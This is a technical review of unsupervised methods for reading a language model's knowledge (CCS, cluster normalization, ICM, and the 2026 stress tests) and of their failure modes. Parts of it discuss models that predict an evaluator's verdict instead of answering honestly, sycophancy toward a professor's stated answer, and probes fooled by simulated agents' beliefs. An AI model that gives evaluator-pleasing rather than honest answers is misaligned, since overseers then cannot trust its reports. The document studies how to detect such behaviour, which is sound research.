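Another commenter replied that a network can't have exponentially many features, because its parameters limit how much it can compute. Roger answered that he used "truth-like feature" to mean only a direction with low CCS loss. Both points can be right, and they affect Burns's hypotheses differently. A model may well compute only a few truth-like features, but a search for directions with low loss would also find very many combinations that the model never uses.

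In his experiments on CCS, Roger found a single direction whose removal left a linear classifier unable to separate true texts from false ones. Collin Burns replied that this suggested there was functionally just one truth-like feature. The inference is weak, because any division of texts into two groups has a direction like this. Removing the direction that joins the two groups' average activations makes the averages equal, and a linear classifier trained in the usual way then does no better with the activations than without them.

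Roger also proposed a way to live with many truth-like features. Instead of identifying the model's own belief, it checks whether any consistent predictor objects to a plan $x$:

$$\text{bad}(x) = \max_{p}\ \text{consistency}(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(x) \neq p(\text{obviously good plans})$$

The score is high if some consistent and prominent predictor puts $x$ on the opposite side from obviously good plans. If the model's own belief is among the predictors, the score will catch every plan that the model believes is bad. It will also reject some harmless plans that only a simulated person would object to, but Roger thought this was acceptable for many uses.

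The critics' first theorem implies that some perfectly consistent labeling always separates $x$ from the good plans, so an unrestricted search would reject everything. Roger recognized that the method needs a standard of simplicity or prominence that excludes uninteresting predictors and keeps the true one. Researchers would no longer have to choose a single predictor, but they would still have to specify what makes a predictor worth considering.

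### The political-beliefs experiment

Varma gave Filan an example of how a simulated belief could appear even when the prompt names no one. A model reads a statement that Republicans would endorse and Democrats would not, and infers what kind of person is probably speaking. The next statement is false, but Republicans would call it true. Varma thought it was unclear whether the most prominent feature would then be the statement's truth or what Republicans believe about it.

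A clear result of this kind would count directly against Burns's hypothesis that truth-like features are few, and the team looked for one. They built a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and checked whether CCS found those beliefs. Mostly it found inconsistent predictors with low accuracy. The team listed several possible explanations besides being wrong:

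- Chinchilla may have been too weak to notice the pattern.
- The code may have had a bug.
- CCS may not have found any robust direction.
- The probes failed to generalize from the training set to the texts that the team used to interpret them. This definitely happened, though it may not explain everything.

They became less confident in the hypothesis but still gave it a probability of about 90 to 95%, except for one author who gave it 75%. The experiment had so many possible faults that it was a poor test, so a small change of mind is reasonable. But their confidence comes from the conceptual argument, not from observing CCS find a group's beliefs.

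Later evidence partly supports the critique. On a dataset of political claims, Canavan and colleagues found that most methods detected a statement's political leaning instead of its truth, although the prompt was clearly about truth. This shows that politics can be more prominent than truth even without an artificial distractor. But whether a claim leans left is different from whether the left believes it, so this result isn't an example of a probe detecting a simulated group's beliefs.

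### Whether the models had beliefs to find

Chinchilla is a base model, trained only to predict text. A commenter on the critique argued that such a model has no beliefs of its own to discover, because it only simulates the people who write text. Further training a model to act as a consistent assistant might create something like its own beliefs. In a base model, the nearest thing to such a belief would be a sort of average human opinion, which the commenter expected to find about halfway through the network, before later layers adjust it to the particular speaker.

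One of the critics replied that they had originally wanted to study how coherent beliefs develop as training turns a model into an agent, but ran into the problems with CCS first. They used Chinchilla for technical and organizational reasons. The critic called the lack of agents in the experiments a significant limitation, but expected simulated knowledge to appear in agents too. The commenter questioned whether even an assistant is a single agent with one set of beliefs, since unusual prompts can bring out quite different characters.

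The possibility that current models have no beliefs limits what either side can conclude. Burns also doubted that these models have beliefs "in any deep sense", and agreed that nobody knew whether the feature CCS finds corresponds to them. If Chinchilla had no beliefs, CCS can't have failed to find them, and the experiments can't show that a better method would fail on a model that has some. Likewise, the accuracy Burns's team reported in 2022 can't show that CCS reads a model's beliefs.

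### How much hope is left

In a poll of five of the six critics, the estimated probability that CCS would not be directly helpful for carrying out alignment strategies was more than 95%. The estimate for unsupervised consistency methods in general was 70%, which leaves a 30% chance that some such method will help, so the critics had not ruled out Burns's wider program. On ELK itself, they returned to their pre-CCS view that a full solution is somewhere between very difficult and "approximately impossible", and that partial solutions are hard but possible.

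The critics also questioned how much the program is needed. In the worst case, avoiding human labels matters most, but consistency probably won't be enough. In many average cases, researchers can probably just use labels, which the critics recommend as a starting point. Burns cared most about a case between these two, in which a model isn't hiding anything but knows things that nobody can label.

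Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2021 ELK report, thought the argument over labels missed the main question, which is how simply a model represents truth. If truth lies along a single direction, reporting it is much simpler than computing answers designed to look true, and methods with or without labels have a good chance of finding it. He thought truth would more likely than not be simple enough, at least until models were some way past human level. He worried more about models whose knowledge isn't closely connected to human language, and wanted tests on systems such as Go programs. He wasn't much impressed that CCS could match zero-shot prompting, since a model should clearly represent whatever it is about to output. He estimated that CCS covered about half the distance from zero-shot prompting to a supervised probe. Measured from the calibrated baseline, CCS covered only about a quarter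 of the distance, or 4.0 of 16.5 points.

Preferring simple reporters is a good way to rule out one that has to calculate what people want to hear, but it works less well against the simulated agents that concern the critics. The critics expect a model to store those agents' beliefs in the same form as its own, which would make the false beliefs as simple to read as the true ones.

Lawrence Chan reviewed Burns's work in January 2024 and took a middle position. He credited Burns with trying a simple idea that many people, including Chan, had expected to fail, and he still wanted more experiments on average-case ELK. But he thought the paper had overstated its results and that CCS in its original form was not especially promising. He guessed that language models have no single "truth" direction and that linear probes are unlikely to solve the worst case. He thought measurements would have to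 show how closely some direction matches truth in the average case.

Varma is more hopeful than the title of his paper suggests. He told Filan that he expected consistency checks combined with human labels to work "pretty well up to some point". Whenever a probe failed, researchers would collect better labels for that kind of situation, so they would rarely have to rely on the probe in situations very different from those they had checked. He credited much of this view to Christiano. The plan is meant for the average case and depends on people noticing when a probe fails.

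Varma is more pessimistic about stronger models because they simulate more agents whose beliefs pass the same checks. A stronger model may also use concepts that have no short description in human language. There is then little reason for it to store them in a form that is easy to put into words, so a linear probe may not find them.

Varma still hopes that models represent truth differently from how they represent other agents' beliefs. In a talk on the work of Farquhar and colleagues, he suggested looking for such differences with interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. A model might have to compute what is true before it can compute what someone else believes, in which case truth would appear in earlier layers or take fewer steps. Burns's team had found that intermediate layers did better than later ones under a misleading prompt, which fits this idea but could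 have other causes. Varma said in 2024 that nobody yet had a candidate for a structural difference that would reliably separate truth from other agents' beliefs.

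## What should a new method have to show, and how have later ones done?

High accuracy on a benchmark can't show that a method has found knowledge, because any other feature that matches the labels would score just as well. Farquhar and colleagues therefore offered their experiments as sanity checks for later methods. Researchers have since repaired the probes, and Burns has worked on a method that uses no probes. None of the methods below passes every check.

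### The sanity checks as a procedure

The checks apply to any method that sorts statements into true and false:

1. Take two versions of a distractor, such as two random words, and give each version to a random half of the questions.
2. Retrain the method on the altered questions.
3. Score it against the right answers and also against the distractor.
4. Repeat with many random seeds and look at the whole spread of scores.
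5. Repeat with several prompts that a sensible person might have chosen.

Because the assignment is random, a method that follows the distractor perfectly gets only about half of the answers right. Researchers need the distractor score as well as the accuracy, since 50% accuracy could also mean that the method found nothing. They also need the whole spread of scores across seeds. If half the seeds score 100% on the distractor and the rest score 50%, no seed scores near the average of 75%.

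Choosing which side of a probe counts as "true" also needs care. In the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice, half of the texts were about companies. A probe that tracked her opinions would be wrong on that half and right on the other, so its accuracy on the whole set would be about 50% whichever side was called "true". Farquhar and colleagues chose the side using only the other topics, so a probe could still turn out to be wrong about companies.

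A method that passes the test has resisted only one distractor. Researchers have to think of a distractor before they can test for it, and the most important ones may be patterns in the data that nobody has noticed.

### Whose knowledge a method has found

Farquhar and colleagues also require that the feature a method finds not be associated with properties other than knowledge, and that it reflect what the particular agent knows rather than knowledge in general. Experiments can show that a method fails the first requirement, but they can't show that it passes, because no list of other properties is complete.

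Testing whether the knowledge is the model's own is harder, because nobody has an independent record of what a model believes, as opposed to what an agent it simulates would believe. Researchers can partly solve this by building "model organisms", which are models trained to have hidden knowledge. They then know what a method should find, but a network may not store planted knowledge the way it stores other knowledge.

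The critics also listed three findings that would make them substantially more hopeful about unsupervised consistency methods:

- a demonstration, from the workings of the network, that an agent's own knowledge is encoded differently from simulated knowledge
- an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect that it will identify the agent's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether the agent's own knowledge is among the features a method has found

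Researchers can already look for a difference in encoding, although Varma knew of no good candidate in 2024. They can also check a proposed loss on paper by asking whether a labeling unrelated to knowledge would score equally well. There is no objective test yet for the agent's own knowledge, and the critics disagreed with one another about how tractable these problems are.

A recent theorem helps explain why a model's answers alone won't provide that test. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes Christiano and colleagues' argument about the direct translator and the human simulator. It proves that a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict rather than one that answers honestly, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes until after training. If the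 evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent will predict the verdict.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. As with the critics' theorems about CCS, real training may favor the honest solution for reasons that the mathematics leaves out. The theorem also covers only training that depends on behavior, so it does not rule out methods that use the network's internals.

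*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight quality, then asking it at deployment for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This might produce true answers, but an ideal evaluator is itself a simulated agent, so those answers wouldn't show what the model believes.

### Repairs to the probes

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early repair. The method averages the activations of the two texts in each contrast pair and clusters pairs with similar averages. It then normalizes the "yes" and "no" texts separately within each cluster, instead of across the whole dataset. Subtracting the cluster's means removes the exclusive-or that misled CCS in the Banana experiment, because among reviews that all end in "Banana", the exclusive-or depends only on the answer word.

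The same step could remove the truth if a cluster contained mostly positive reviews, just as ordinary normalization can with unbalanced data. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the averages contain no information about the knowledge they want, and they say this seems to hold in practice.

On Mistral-7B with random words added, cluster normalization raised the average accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and that of PCA from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, CCS rose from 56% to 77%, but PCA only from 68% to 69%. The method didn't reduce the effect of prompt wording, since CCS was about ten points more accurate with the Professor Smith prompt than with a plain one, with or without normalization. Laurito and colleagues say that cluster normalization doesn't separate a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge.

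Their experiments only partly replicate the critique. When Alice gave her opinion, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B were near chance on sentiment, but only a few tracked her opinion. CCS was misled more often on other models. The anti-capitalist experiment did not replicate on any of the three models they tried, and CCS stayed accurate on them even without the repair.

Schouten and Bloem studied why CCS tends to find prominent features by training probes on Llama-2-7B with one term of the loss removed. On Amazon reviews, accuracy was 93% with both terms, 94% without the consistency term, and 67% without the confidence term. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe toward directions along which the activations vary most. The tendency to find prominent features therefore comes partly from the loss itself, and the consistency term, which expresses a rule of logic, contributes little.

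Their replacement measures consistency relative to how much the activations vary. For a direction of unit length, let $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ be the scores of the two texts in pair $i$. One version of the method ranks directions by

$$\sum_i (s_i^+ - s_i^-)^2 - \sum_i \left[(s_i^+)^2 + (s_i^-)^2\right] = -2\sum_i s_i^+ s_i^-$$

This is the last term of the variance that PCA maximizes, and it rewards scores of opposite sign. Solving the eigenproblem gives a complete list of perpendicular directions, with a value for each, and doesn't depend on a random start. On a dataset of logical inferences, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 seeds, while the eigenproblem gave a single answer with 82% accuracy.

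The list is most useful when the top direction isn't truth. COPA is a dataset of questions about the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and CCS averaged only 59% on it. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores on the top direction and saw that it tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The next direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. This is a natural case of what the critics feared, a distractor that nobody had put there. (The second component of ordinary PCA reached 71%, so the gain comes from looking past the top direction more than from the new formula.)

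Schouten and Bloem see an advantage in having several consistent directions. One value that stands out suggests that the pairs isolate a single feature, while several similar values suggest that they don't. With statements about cities, some containing "not", the method found separate directions for whether the statement was true, whether it would be true without the "not", and whether it contained "not". But the ranking doesn't show which direction represents truth, and on COPA they needed labels to identify it.

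### Burns's later work

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Burns is one of the authors, as are Fabien Roger and Sam Marks. ICM doesn't read activations. It searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another, and then fine-tunes the model on them. The score for a labeled dataset $D$ is

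$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labeled examples}) - I(D)$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model assigns to label $y_i$ for example $x_i$, $I(D)$ is the number of logical contradictions (such as two different answers to one problem both labeled true), and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model rates most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

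| Accuracy (%) | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuned on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is a math solution correct?) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA (is an answer true?) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca (which response is better?) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The last column uses correct labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and crowdworkers' judgments for Alpaca. ICM performs nearly as well as training on correct labels, which CCS never came close to doing. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant matched a version trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

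Wen and colleagues cite the critics' objection that many prominent features satisfy logical consistency, and say that mutual predictability addresses it. This answer is incomplete because a labeling that calls every "Banana" review true is also easy to predict after a few examples, so the score alone doesn't exclude it. The search might still be unlikely to reach such a labeling, but they didn't run the random-distractor check. They did test bad starting points, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately even when every initial label was wrong.

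Their closest test to a distractor used pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun. They defined that poem as the better one, asked the model which was better, and found that ICM did no better than guessing. They present this as a limitation, since ICM can't elicit a concept that isn't salient to the model. As a distractor test, though, the result is mildly encouraging, because the word "sun" separated the poems perfectly and ICM still didn't label them by it. Accuracy near chance doesn't show what the labels were based on instead.

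ICM continues Burns's attempt to use what models know without depending on human judges. In one test, the model had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 80%, as good as training on the correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%. Unlike Burns's program, ICM is not designed to find the model's own beliefs. Researchers name a concept in the prompt, the model applies it, and success is measured by agreement with a benchmark. Wen and colleagues say that people still have to check whether the model interprets the concept as intended.

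By 2023, Burns had already moved from unsupervised methods to weak supervision, which his paper on weak-to-strong generalization uses to draw out a stronger model's abilities. Wen and colleagues describe unsupervised elicitation as the special case that ignores the weak supervision.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers $\pi$ as its log probability under the model, and prove a lower bound on accuracy. The bound is the accuracy on $N$ labeled examples minus a penalty:

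$$\text{penalty}(\pi) = \sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 P(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Coherent answers have a high $P(\pi)$ and therefore a small penalty. This is the kind of principled argument that CCS lacked, but it doesn't produce the loss that the critics asked for. The penalty becomes infinite as $N$ goes to zero, so the bound guarantees nothing without labels. Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture for that case. Their result also concerns only accuracy and doesn't establish whose beliefs the answers express. ICM optimizes a variant of their objective that they found hard to analyze.

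### The 2026 stress tests

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues, again including Roger, tested a wide range of methods on data closer to real use. They used Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS and PCA, they tried bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels examples and then relabels them over several rounds while seeing its previous labels. They used this instead of ICM because earlier work had found that it produced about equally accurate labels with much less compute. They also trained an "easy-to-hard" probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would carry over to harder questions.

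They hoped to do better in two ways. One was to combine many probes into an ensemble, in case the most prominent feature was wrong but another was right. The other was to add easy labels to an unsupervised method, either by training a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together or by giving more weight to the ensemble members that did well on the easy task. With this weighting, a probe that ranks the easy statements perfectly gets about 150 times the weight of one that ranks them at random.

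Canavan and colleagues gave the unsupervised probes two advantages in their tests. They used labels to decide which side of a probe meant "true", as Burns's team had, and they chose the layer where CCS did best on unmodified math problems.

#### Distractors in math problems

For each GSM8K problem, the model saw one correct and one incorrect solution and judged the claim that the first was more correct. The experimenters attached a distractor to one of the solutions at random. In the sycophancy version, the prompt attributed that solution's answer to a professor, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the distractor was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense. Cluster normalization did not appreciably help with the professor distractor.

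Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. That fits the critique, but they infer the salience from the damage, so it isn't independent evidence. A professor's answer, unlike an exclamation point, is also normally some evidence about the truth, so relying on it makes sense for a model that can't solve the problem.

#### Two real features in competition

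The other tests used distractors already present in the data. LIAR contains political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched the political labels better for every method except ensembles of PCA probes.

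The 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information needed to tell whether many of these statements are true, which would lower its accuracy on facts. But that doesn't explain why the answers followed politics when the prompt was about facts. LIAR is therefore better evidence for the critique than Banana and Shed were, because truth and politics are both features of the data itself and the prompt specifies which one to use.

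Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that followed toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely. PCA ensembles resisted the distractor only on LIAR, and bootstrapped prompting only on Civil Comments. Training on the CCS loss and easy labels together failed on both datasets. Without labels for the real task, nobody could have known in advance which method to trust, or noticed afterwards that a method had failed.

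#### Confidence on questions without a factual answer

In the test that mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, a good method should give the opinions scores in the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the total variance that comes from differences among the math scores:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

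$G$ stands for the math scores, $P$ for the political ones, and $\mu$ for their means. The value is 1 if every political statement gets the average math score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, including some that ranked the math solutions well. If the means are equal, a value below 0.6 implies that the political scores varied at least two thirds as much as the math scores.

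The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to tell math from politics, partly because the data mixed two such different kinds of text. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting marked all the liberal answers as correct. These failures don't settle whether Burns's confidence test would work, because a model may treat matters of opinion differently from factual questions that people can't answer.

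#### Rare failures

The last tests varied the share of true and false examples in training. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA got much worse when every training solution was correct, as expected from the effect of normalization on unbalanced data. But that effect doesn't explain why they did as well as with balanced data, or better, when every solution was incorrect.

A more realistic dataset contained sequences of computer commands, some of which installed a malicious program. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87, although its only labels were about the sizes of numbers. The same probe scored 0.67 on the smaller model, less than the 0.75 that CCS scored with balanced data.

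Even this dataset has a possible distractor. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a probe could gain some accuracy by detecting that model's commands.
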